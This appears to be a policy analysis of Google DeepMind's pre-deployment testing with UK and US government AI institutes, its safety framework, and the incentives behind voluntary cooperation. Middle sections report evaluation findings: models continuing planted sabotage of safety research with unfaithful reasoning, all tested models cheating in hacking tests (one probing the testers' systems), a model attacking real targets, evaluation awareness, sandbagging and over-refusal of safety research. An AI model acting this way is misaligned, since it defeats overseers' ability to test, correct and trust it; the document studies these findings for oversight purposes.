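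Several companies disclosed less than Google. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba reported nothing about outside testing. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned tests but did not name the testers. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, named a research academy under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as a tester. Google's disclosure was therefore about average among the eight companies, but well behind that of its two closest competitors.

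The governments' own publications show the same difference, with reports on OpenAI and Anthropic models but apparently no comparable report on a Gemini model. The two institutes' joint report on OpenAI's o1 named the model and described its strengths, including, according to NIST, its ability to solve additional cryptography hacking challenges. In September 2026 AISI published a simulation study in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models. A month later AISI published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had behaved badly in its July incident. These reports were not all flattering, and the last one followed an accident, so they are not simply a reward for companies that cooperate.

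### Untested or undisclosed?

The lack of a published government result for Gemini is weak evidence that no test took place. By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 leading models, but it has published named reports on only some of them and pooled the results of many tests in its trends report. Narayan's answer to Parliament shows that the British government also has a policy of not confirming which models it has.

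The same silence would follow if Google had given the institute nothing, so outsiders have to rely on other evidence. That evidence is enough to conclude that tests of Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro took place, or very probably did, and that the companies and governments kept the details private. The US government's access to Argon is publicly known, but its results are unpublished. The evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Flash models and Carbon is too thin to support a conclusion either way. Isaac and Larter's statement that Google tests its "most capable models" with UK AISI makes a test of Gemini 3.1 Pro somewhat more likely than a test of the Flash models.

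Some of the secrecy protects the public from attackers. The commercial sensitivities that Narayan also cited are a weaker reason, because they belong mainly to the companies, which can choose to disclose their own information. OpenAI and Anthropic did so when they named the institutes. Google did the same in August 2025, and there is no sign that this harmed it. Google could add the name of the government institute, the date it received the model and the version it tested to each model card without giving attackers useful information.

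## Do the tests cover misalignment as well as misuse?

UK AISI tests models for misalignment as well as misuse, but the models named in its main published misalignment tests all come from Anthropic or OpenAI. CAISI concentrates on hacking, biology and chemistry, and the classified US review that began in 2026 covers only hacking. Google DeepMind's own rules cover misalignment. According to the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google could not rule out that Argon had reached the company's lowest threshold for losing control of a model.

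### How Google decides that a model is dangerous

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of rules first published in May 2024, sorts severe risks into four domains. Three are kinds of misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. The fourth combines misalignment with the ability of AI to do AI research.

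In each domain, Google identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm, then works out the minimum abilities the model would need. That minimum is a critical capability level. A model reaches the level for hacking if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition sets no numerical threshold, so much depends on the judgement of Google's staff. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

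Google may skip its usual assessment before low-risk releases, such as a trial with a few trusted testers. It can still launch a model that reaches a critical level if an internal governance body accepts Google's safety case, the argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. That body may consider what competitors have released. If a rival's public model has the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, Google may judge that its own release adds little risk.

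Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier, called tracked capability levels, for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of the two levels concerns weapons, and the other, "Stealth and Situational Awareness", concerns misalignment. Situational awareness here means the ability to discover and use details of the model's setting, and stealth means the ability to get past basic oversight. A model reaches this second level when it has enough of both that, without added protection, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

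The two critical levels above it are both about AI research. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Google therefore has no critical level for misalignment itself, but treats research ability as something that makes misalignment, misuse and structural risks worse.

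Google may judge these two levels using both tests and its own records of how much AI speeds up its research. The institute could see those records through the information exchange in the UK memorandum.

Google writes that it "may engage relevant external actors, including governments", where appropriate. Its wording on warning governments is a little firmer. If Google judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", it aims to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities where this will help safety. That information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk, subject to confidentiality. A model that reached only a tracked level would not meet this condition.

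### What the two governments test

The table sets Google's domains beside the work of the government bodies. It separates misalignment from AI research, which Google combines.

| Risk in Google's framework | UK AISI | CAISI and US security agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Tests in biology and chemistry | Tests in biology and chemistry; nuclear questions possible in classified settings |
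| Hacking | Tests, including simulated networks | Tests by CAISI and a separate classified review |
| Harmful manipulation | Planned joint research with Google DeepMind on social and emotional effects | Not among CAISI's named priorities |
| AI research ability | Information exchange with Google; tests of whether models sabotage safety research | Not among CAISI's named priorities |
| Misalignment | Tests for sabotage, cheating and evaluation awareness | Research on cheating in tests |

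CAISI's remit covers Google's misuse domains well, except for manipulation. Governments have no secret knowledge about misaligned AI comparable to what they know about weapons and hostile states, and CAISI's small budget would limit what it could do if it took on misalignment too.

The American tests would probably still not check whether a Gemini model is inclined to deceive the people supervising it. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman for CAISI, treats the subject only as a problem for measuring ability.

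UK AISI still studies misalignment, though its change of name in 2025 might suggest otherwise. Much of its most detailed published work in 2026 is about models that do things nobody asked them to do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a mandate that shifted twice in 15 months, from broad AI safety towards narrower national security, but the institute's research since then does not fit that description very well.

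### Would a model sabotage safety research?

In one set of tests, UK AISI examined whether a model would undermine AI safety research while working as an assistant inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) covers four models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.

Suppose a researcher asks a model to write training examples that will make an AI system less inclined to preserve itself. The model can do the job properly or quietly write poor examples. In some scenarios the system to be changed has the same name as the model doing the work, so the task threatens the model's continued existence in its present form. The testers could then compare its behaviour with how it handled the same task on another system. They also varied the purpose of the research, the method, and whether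 the model worked alone or with a user.

A second AI model took the place of a real researcher as the user. It invented the results of the commands that the tested model ran, and it could rewind the conversation to try a different approach. The testers copied the tools and working habits of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to make the setting more convincing.

The tests found no sabotage by any of the four models. An AI grader flagged some cases, but when people read a sample of them, every one was a false alarm. The pre-release versions of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, particularly with research that would reduce a model's autonomy. An open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, because the researcher knows the work has not been done. Frequent refusals would still be a nuisance in a laboratory that depended on such models.

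UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers a later round of tests, which used 297 scenarios and four newer Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The institute again reported no spontaneous sabotage, and the refusals had almost disappeared in the two newest models.

The institute also added a harder test, giving each model a record of earlier work in which the model appeared to have already begun the sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent and Opus 4.7 in none.

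Mythos Preview was also much more likely to hide what it was doing. When the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage, its private reasoning did not match its visible output in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The institute does not know why. The situation is artificial because a model would seldom take over a half-finished act of sabotage, though this could happen when several models share a job.

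### All five models cheated

UK AISI's July 2026 study of cheating used ordinary hacking tests instead of invented scenarios about safety research. The models had to find hidden text in a simulated system while staying within stated limits. The institute counted an action as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task to take a shortcut to the goal. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

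The institute ran each of five models 475 times and used another AI model to read the records. All five tried to cheat in some runs. The rates appear in the report by Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*:

| Model | Share of runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
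| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the monitor may have missed some attempts. The institute checks its published test results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has inflated them.

In the most striking case, the testers had accidentally set an impossible task. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* notes that "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive. Some models described their actions as allowed and may have misunderstood the rules.

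Neither asking the models afterwards nor reading their chain of thought settled the matter. When asked, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time. In their chain of thought, they often wrote nothing about the forbidden action, and sometimes they considered whether it was cheating and went ahead.

More capable models did not cheat more often. The institute suggests that the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its models, so the public could take a low rate as some evidence that the company trains them carefully. Unfortunately, the study did not include Gemini.

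Google has published little to fill the gap. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) criticises the company for disclosing neither numerical scores nor cheating statistics for its hacking tests. The criticism about scores is too harsh, because Google reported some for Gemini 3 Pro. Since then Google has included a section on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach" in the Argon report. Specification gaming means following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose. This is Google's own assessment, though, and UK AISI has not published a comparable rate for Argon.

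### Where Gemini comes in

None of UK AISI's published misalignment results is known to include a Gemini model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which followed the institute's July incident, in which AI agents acted against real people during a hacking test, reports similar problems "in other models across providers". Gemini may be among them, but the paper's summary does not name them.

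The joint research on monitoring chains of thought that Isaac and Larter announced could also produce results about Gemini. The earlier joint paper they cite argued that such monitoring is valuable but did not test particular models for misalignment.

The institute may well have tested Gemini for misalignment without disclosing it, as it has done with other tests. If so, the testers' level of access matters more than it does for hacking. In the sabotage study, testers could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models but not that of GPT-5. In the cheating study, they lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Google's agreement with the British government leaves open whether the institute can read Gemini's raw reasoning.

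### When a model suspects a test

A hacking test measures what a model can do, while a misalignment test is meant to measure what a model tends to do when the consequences are real. If the model recognises that it is being tested, the result may only show how it behaves during tests.

Models have recognised tests for some time. Fortune (2025) reported that in a trial for political flattery, Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied "I think you're testing me" and asked the testers to be honest about it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, December 2026) reported that in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

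Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43 per cent, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for earlier models, but it counts something narrower, namely signs inside the model that its awareness of a test had shaped one of its choices. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that Anthropic offers little estimate of how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or whether it makes that behaviour better or worse.

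UK AISI has tried to make its tests more realistic, with partial success. When Souly and colleagues ran everyday programming tasks through their simulation, models could hardly tell the results from real use. The best model guessed correctly 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The sabotage scenarios remained easier to recognise. The pre-release Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 17.1 per cent of cases when it could reason first, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 per cent. More realistic detail probably cannot solve this entirely, because a request to weaken the safety training of one's own successor is suspicious in any setting.

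However, a model that suspects a test does not always behave better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the 43 runs the institute gave it. When Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation, the model often reasoned, for reasons that did not hold up, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it acknowledged that attacking would harm real people.

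They conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This seems right, and it means that bad behaviour in a test is a serious warning, while good behaviour is only mildly reassuring. Such tests are still worth running. In Anthropic's simulations, for example, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of runs, down from roughly 80 per cent for the earlier Mythos model, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

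### Capability tests as a backstop

The best reply to the problem of evaluation awareness is that testers do not need to know a model's goals if they can show that it lacks the skill to do serious harm. A model that cannot break into a computer or avoid simple monitoring is not very dangerous, whatever its goals. UK AISI's and CAISI's hacking tests measure some of the skills a misaligned model would need, so they are relevant to misalignment even though their main purpose is to prevent misuse.

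Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness follows the same logic. As long as a model clearly lacks those abilities, the company can leave open the harder question of the model's aims. This argument depends on the model performing as well as it can in the tests. Google seems to take seriously the risk that it won't, since the weapons chapter of the Argon report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

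The argument became harder to use with Argon because Google could not rule out that the model had the abilities in question. Google could no longer argue that the model was incapable, so it had to rely on evidence about how Argon tends to behave and on the systems that monitor it. Google did not conclude that Argon definitely had those abilities or that the model was trying to escape human control.

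Google's rules then call for repeated assessments of the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company. If that internal risk is too high, Google must add safeguards, and it gives the example of monitoring the model's chain of thought. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AISI technical report, concludes from pre-deployment tests that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected. The report's summary doesn't single out Gemini, so Google's monitoring may be more reliable than the general trend suggests.

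Argon looked more advanced in some respects than in others. Google found no significant end-to-end speed-up of its AI research, which the first of its two critical levels is meant to detect. But it found that AI was starting to automate parts of the work, with people still involved.

An outside check would be valuable on loss of control, where the Argon report makes its most uncertain judgement, but the report gives little sign of one. It has a section on external testing for each kind of misuse, but none in its assessments of the loss-of-control thresholds or of the overall risk of losing control. Outside testers may still have contributed, and Google did bring in testers who looked for sabotage and deception in Gemini 3 Pro.

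### Harm before the launch

Pre-deployment testing also rests on the assumption that the danger begins when the public gets the model. This is largely true of misuse, because criminals cannot use an unreleased model unless they steal it. But a misaligned model could do harm earlier, while the company's own staff use it to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. Google's staff were using Argon for coding and research before its limited release.

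In Google's framework, safeguards against misuse apply to external releases, but safeguards against misalignment also apply to "high-risk" internal uses, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. Once a model has reached a threshold, a governance body must accept the remaining risk before such uses begin.

The timing is less satisfactory. Google promises a full assessment before a model's first external release, and it reviews internal uses only for models that have reached a threshold. Staff could therefore be using a model in sensitive work before Google has established that it needs a review. Google says it also checks versions of a model throughout development, which should narrow the gap, but only "as appropriate".

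Government tests may come later still. American officials reportedly want nearly finished models, and Google's British agreement sets no date for access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* goes further, arguing that pre-deployment evaluation cannot be the centre of policy on loss of control and that the emphasis should move to staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation.

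Earlier access would answer part of this objection. UK AISI has already tested pre-release versions of several Claude models, and its sabotage scenarios simulate internal deployment, so it can study the danger without placing anyone inside the company. Google could give the institute a version of Gemini when staff first start to use it for research, instead of shortly before launch. The tests would have to be repeated on later versions, which would take time the institute is short of. They would also show how the model behaves, but not whether Google's internal monitoring would catch sabotage. The institute would need information about the company, as well as access to the model, to assess that.

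*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that no mechanism requires anyone to inform Parliament or the public when a laboratory declines to provide a model before release. Google's promise to warn governments would not have covered Argon's result either, because the threshold that Google could not rule out is in the lower tier. Officials may have learned of the result privately, through the agreements or the American review, but the public learned of it from the Argon report.

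## What does cooperation cost Google, and what does it gain?

No public document gives the cost of Google's cooperation with government testers. The costs that outsiders can estimate look small for a company of Google's size, and most of the gains would benefit the company even if no one there worried about dangerous AI. Outsiders can't learn anything about Google's motives from its cooperation without knowing how the cost differs between a company that worries about dangerous AI and one that doesn't.

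### Signals and cheap talk

The theory of costly signals comes from the study of the job market. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how an employer can tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them, when he can see only things like their education. In his numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Education costs the weaker group twice as much, counting effort as well as money.

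Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that threshold raises a worker's wage by 1 but costs a weaker worker 1.5 and an abler worker 0.75, so only the abler worker gets the education. Education makes nobody more productive here, but it sorts the workers perfectly, as would any threshold between 1 and 2 units.

Expense alone would not sort them. Spence points out that if education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. For AI companies, the condition is:

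cost to a concerned company < benefit of the action < cost to an unconcerned company

Government testing might be less of a burden for a company that is concerned about safety, because it values the findings. If testers discovered that a Gemini model could help someone make a biological weapon, such a company would want to know and would probably delay the launch anyway, while an unconcerned company would care only about the delay. But if the test can't lead to anything the company would dislike, the burden is about the same for both.

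Spence also notes that a signal can be informative about one ability and useless for another. Similarly, a company that readily submits its models to hacking tests might show that it is concerned about misuse, but not whether it is concerned about misalignment. Google's wealth also makes its cooperation harder to interpret, because it might be able to bear a delay that would ruin a start-up even if it cared little about the danger.

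Economists call messages that cost nothing to send "cheap talk". *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose message influences what a less informed receiver does. The sender reports only a broad range within which the truth lies, and how much the receiver learns depends on how closely their interests align. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*, the sender can reveal everything if their interests coincide, but the receiver learns nothing useful if they are directly opposed.

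Google and the British government both want to prevent a catastrophic attack carried out with Gemini, but they may disagree about how long a launch should wait. Under the theory, we would expect statements that are true but vague, such as Google DeepMind's claim that it partners with UK AISI "to test our most capable models". That claim is somewhat more credible than cheap talk, because the institute would know if it were false and Google has to deal with the institute again. Spence similarly argues that people who are prominent in their market can earn a reputation for honest signals in a way that an occasional job seeker can't.

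### A worked example with invented numbers

Imagine 200 AI companies, 100 of which are seriously concerned about misuse and misalignment. Outsiders can't tell which ones. A government offers all 200 a testing agreement that takes little work and can't delay a release, and 95 of the concerned companies and 85 of the others sign it.

Now suppose the government offers a different agreement, under which a bad result could delay a release, and 80 concerned companies sign but only 20 unconcerned ones do. All these numbers are invented, and the real shares are unknown.

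| | Easy agreement | Agreement that could delay a release |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned companies that sign | 95 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Unconcerned companies that sign | 85 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Chance that a company that signs is concerned | 53% | 80% |
| Chance that a company that refuses is concerned | 25% | 20% |

The easy agreement has 180 signatories, 95 of them concerned, so a signature raises the probability that a company is concerned only from 50 per cent to about 53. The demanding agreement has 100 signatories, 80 of them concerned. Some unconcerned companies still sign it, perhaps because they want defence contracts, and some concerned ones refuse, perhaps because they don't trust the testers with their models.

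Outsiders learn much more about a company when it refuses the easy agreement than when it signs. Only 20 companies refuse, and 15 of them are unconcerned. Signing requires so little that a company's reason for refusing is either a good one or reveals something about the company.

Signing an easy agreement also shouldn't resolve a disagreement between people who started with different opinions of a company. A sceptic who thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the company was concerned should move to about 22 per cent after it signs, and an admirer who started at 80 per cent should move to about 82. The demanding agreement would move the sceptic to 50 per cent.

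Neither of Google's two agreements is publicly known to let testers delay a launch, and the British one doesn't promise access before release.

### What cooperation costs

Computing power is probably the cheapest part of cooperation. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts on UK AISI's hardest simulated network, which typically cost $168 each at customer prices, or about $2,000 in all. A full set of tests needs many more runs, but the bill would still be trivial for Google.

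Google doesn't publish how much staff time government testing takes. The best available figure for comparison is the size of the team that assesses Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a news item on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the team has 90 specialists. If five of them worked full-time helping government testers, which is a guess, they would be about 6 per cent of the team. Classified tests add some work. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues), a client note by the law firm Skadden, advises developers to plan for staff with security clearances.

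Government testing may even save Google money compared with other outside testing. Google told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it pays outside testers for their time, regardless of what they conclude. In the same survey, OpenAI listed CAISI and UK AISI among the testers with which it has no financial ties. If Google has the same arrangement, it gets the institutes' expertise for free, because taxpayers cover their salaries.

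A delayed launch could cost Google far more. Under the June executive order, the US government can have a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, and Levi and colleagues warn customers to prepare for later launches. But a company that knows about the 30 days in advance can use them to finish its own tests, documents and marketing. The review delays the launch only if the model is otherwise ready or the testers find something that takes time to fix.

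There is no public evidence that a government test has ever delayed a Gemini model. According to its survey answers, Google gave outside testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro at most two to three weeks of continuous access before release. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the longest period was three to five weeks. The shorter period may reflect a smaller update, since Google told the institute that Gemini 3 Pro was its last "new" flagship under its safety framework. Two or three weeks is short enough to fit into ordinary launch preparations.

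Google has accepted a larger commercial cost at least once, when it initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public, as AFP reported. Nobody has publicly linked that decision to a government test, so it is better evidence of Google's caution than of its support for such testing.

Sharing an unreleased model also exposes secrets. Rivals would like to know what the next Gemini can do and when it will be released, and thieves would like to steal the model. The executive order provides for protecting confidential information and intellectual property, and for guarding against dishonest insiders. Google may also worry that staff who move between the institutes and rival companies will take knowledge with them, though this is conjecture.

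Google has limited this exposure. It told the Future of Life Institute that the most access it gave outside testers to Gemini 3.1 Pro was a version with the safety filters switched off. OpenAI and Meta both gave at least one tester a helpful-only version, which would be more dangerous if it leaked. Google listed three private testers and no government institute in its answer, so UK AISI or CAISI may have had deeper access than the survey shows.

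A bad finding would do little harm to Google's public reputation as long as nobody published it. Google says it has the final say on what its model cards and technical reports include about outside tests. Testers may also want findings kept private. OpenAI said in its response to the survey that some findings stay internal because the testers want them to, and gave some of the testing by CAISI and UK AISI as an example.

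Officials' response to a bad finding could do Google more harm. In June the US government used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market, and a government that learned something alarming about Gemini could try the same. This may be the biggest risk of cooperating, and a company unconcerned about safety would have more reason to fear it. But refusing might also attract the government's attention, so it is unclear whether taking part raises or lowers this risk.

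### What Google gains

The most respectable gain is knowledge, because the institutes employ specialists in weapons and hacking, and the American one can work with classified information that Google can't get elsewhere. Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025 that outside experts bring "fresh perspectives and diverse expertise" to its work. Even a company unconcerned about safety would want some of this help, because a Gemini model that helped criminals attack a hospital would do great damage to the company's business as well as to the victims.

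Cooperation also brings goodwill, which nobody can measure, and a say in the rules. Google gave feedback on a non-public draft of the US testing framework. An institute that works with Gemini every few months will probably build tests that suit the way Google works, though there is no direct evidence of this.

Cooperation could weaken the case for binding rules, since politicians can point to testing that already happens. The Future of Life Institute found in its index that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It recommends that Google DeepMind "align public-policy positions with stated safety commitments from leadership". If Google opposes a binding law while praising voluntary tests, it becomes more plausible that it cooperates to avoid regulation, though it could also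 sincerely believe that the law is badly written.

Levi and colleagues think the US framework for voluntary testing could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight, because the government would by then have the tests and staff and be used to reviewing models. A company determined to avoid regulation would have reason to hesitate before helping the government build that capacity.

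Finally, Google sells to governments. Its agreement with the UK government formally separates cooperation from procurement, and both parties say in it that they do not intend to create a conflict of interest in a future purchase.

In the United States, Levi and colleagues expect that companies that stay out of the framework may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, getting early access to federal cybersecurity resources, and being chosen as trusted partners. This is a forecast by lawyers, and the order itself doesn't provide for any of these penalties. Google has a lot to lose if the forecast is right. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review*, published in May 2026, mentions a separate classified agreement between Google and the US Department of War, whose full text is not public.

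The known costs are small and the likely gains are substantial, so a company in Google's position would probably have signed both agreements whether or not it was concerned. The signatures are therefore weak evidence either way, and they don't show that Google is unconcerned.

### Early in Britain, late in America

Google DeepMind says it has worked with UK AISI since November 2023, but it signed an agreement with CAISI only in May 2026, about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic did.

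Google DeepMind signed the American agreement while the White House, according to Axios, was considering pre-clearance of new models. In terms of Spence's condition, such pressure raises the benefit of signing for every company. Once that benefit exceeds the costs even for an unconcerned company, every company signs, and signing no longer distinguishes concerned companies from unconcerned ones.

The 20 months before that may be more revealing. The agreements the Biden administration offered in 2024 seem to have been fairly undemanding, and the example with invented numbers suggests that staying out of an easy agreement should count against a company more than joining counts in its favour. But Google says it was testing models with the British institute throughout that period, which a company hostile to government testing would be unlikely to do. The delay therefore counts against Google a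 little, but less than it would if the company had avoided both governments.

The British cooperation is better evidence of concern because it began without a comparable threat and continued through 2025, when the new US administration was playing down AI safety. It continued for more than two years, even though Google could have quietly withdrawn with each new model.

Google DeepMind also had incentives to cooperate. In November 2023 the British government was hosting a summit on AI safety, the company is based in London, and refusing would have embarrassed its chief executive in front of the prime minister. Nearly every other large developer was cooperating too, so Google DeepMind's cooperation is weak evidence about the company in particular.

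Anthropic and OpenAI have since gone further than Google. In September 2026 they committed to "embedding" independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). An evaluator who works inside a company can see much more than one who receives a nearly finished model, so a company unconcerned about safety should find this harder to accept. Google is not publicly known to have made a similar commitment. But Anthropic and OpenAI acted under mounting public and political pressure, so their motives are no easier to judge than Google's were in May.

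### Does the motive matter?

Someone who cares about preventing harm might reasonably think Google's motives matter little, since testers can find weaknesses in Gemini whatever Google's reasons for inviting them. UK AISI learned to build simulated networks by watching successive models solve them, and it could not have learned as quickly without access. If Parliament or Congress ever makes testing compulsory, officials who have practised on real models will do it better.

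Voluntary cooperation also creates expectations. Google's public claim about testing with UK AISI gives journalists and lawmakers reason to ask questions that would have made little sense in 2022, before the institute existed.

*Key Institutional Considerations* argues that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies, which exposes evaluators to capture. An institute that could lose access at short notice may choose gentler tests or soften its findings, perhaps without ever noticing. If that happened, voluntary testing would give the public false reassurance, which could be worse than no reassurance at all.

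### The chemical industry tried it first

The best-known study of a voluntary scheme like this is about the chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Members were told to reduce waste continuously, but not by how much. They assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

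King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They used the emissions that American factories had to report, weighted each chemical by toxicity, and compared each factory with others of its size and type. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved no faster than non-members. In some calculations they improved more slowly, but this was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies.

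Some companies may have used membership to hide poor performance. If everyone belongs to the same scheme, outsiders find it harder to pick out the bad performers. An easy agreement that almost every company signs creates the same problem.

King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. Their calculations also explain only a small part of why some companies improved faster than others.

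But King and Lenox also found that the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and that non-members began to improve faster after the programme started. They suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it. If something similar happened in AI, Google's cooperation might do most good by making it awkward for a rival to refuse testing.

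In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that effective programmes draw on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

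Google's testing agreements already involve third parties, which puts them ahead of the chemical industry's early Responsible Care program. The threat of regulation also backed the agreements in the United States. That threat makes Google's American signature poor evidence of concern about safety, but it may make the arrangement more likely to work. The agreements have no known penalties for a company that withdraws, and the chemical industry's experience suggests that such penalties matter.

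### How well AI companies have kept their promises

In 2023 the White House persuaded Google and other companies to make eight voluntary commitments on AI, including outside testing and sharing information about risks with governments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. Google scored 23 out of 30, or 76.7 per cent, which was third among 16 companies, behind OpenAI at 83.3 per cent and Anthropic at 80 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

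Wang and colleagues did not give Google the point for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned it, through their agreements with the American institute. This is a little unfair to Google if it was already testing with the British institute, but they credited only what companies had disclosed themselves, so their scores measure openness as much as conduct. However, Google was one of only two companies to earn the point for giving trust and safety teams real authority, because its teams assess products before launch.

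The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index was less favourable, with its seven reviewers giving Google DeepMind a C, or 2.01 out of 4.3. The company again came third, this time out of nine, behind Anthropic (2.66) and OpenAI (2.28). The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and its grades rest on the reviewers' judgement, so the ranking is more useful than the exact score. The institute also found that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if its models approached a red line.

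Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' written safety rules against 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic's rules scored highest, at 34 per cent, so Google's scored no higher than that. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they found the commitments too vague to show whether a company had kept them.

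Companies also rewrite their commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available public version of the 12 companies' frameworks, including four from Google DeepMind, and traced 710 commitments from one version to the next. He found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. He counted 64 per cent of material changes as silent, meaning the company's own account of the revision didn't clearly identify them. A more lenient count, which excludes changes the company had partly announced, gives 30 per cent. Changes that weakened a commitment were silent more often than changes that strengthened one, at 70 per cent against 52.

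These figures pool several companies, so they don't show how often Google DeepMind did this. An AI model also did the first round of coding, and nobody independently checked Zhu's decisions. But the pattern weakens the argument that voluntary promises create expectations, because outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if they notice when it changes. Google's commitment to involve outsiders "where required or appropriate" is so loose that the company could stop inviting governments without revising it.

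## Would Google accept testing that could stop a release?

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, came close to asking for testing that could stop a release when he proposed a US-led body to review frontier models before release. But Google does not appear to have backed any of the bills in Congress that would let the government stop a launch, and its policy staff have warned against rules that slow approvals or expose trade secrets. In Europe, a regulator can already take Google's models off the market.

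### Four strengths of testing

Suppose testers find that an unreleased Gemini model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent. What happens next depends on the rules.

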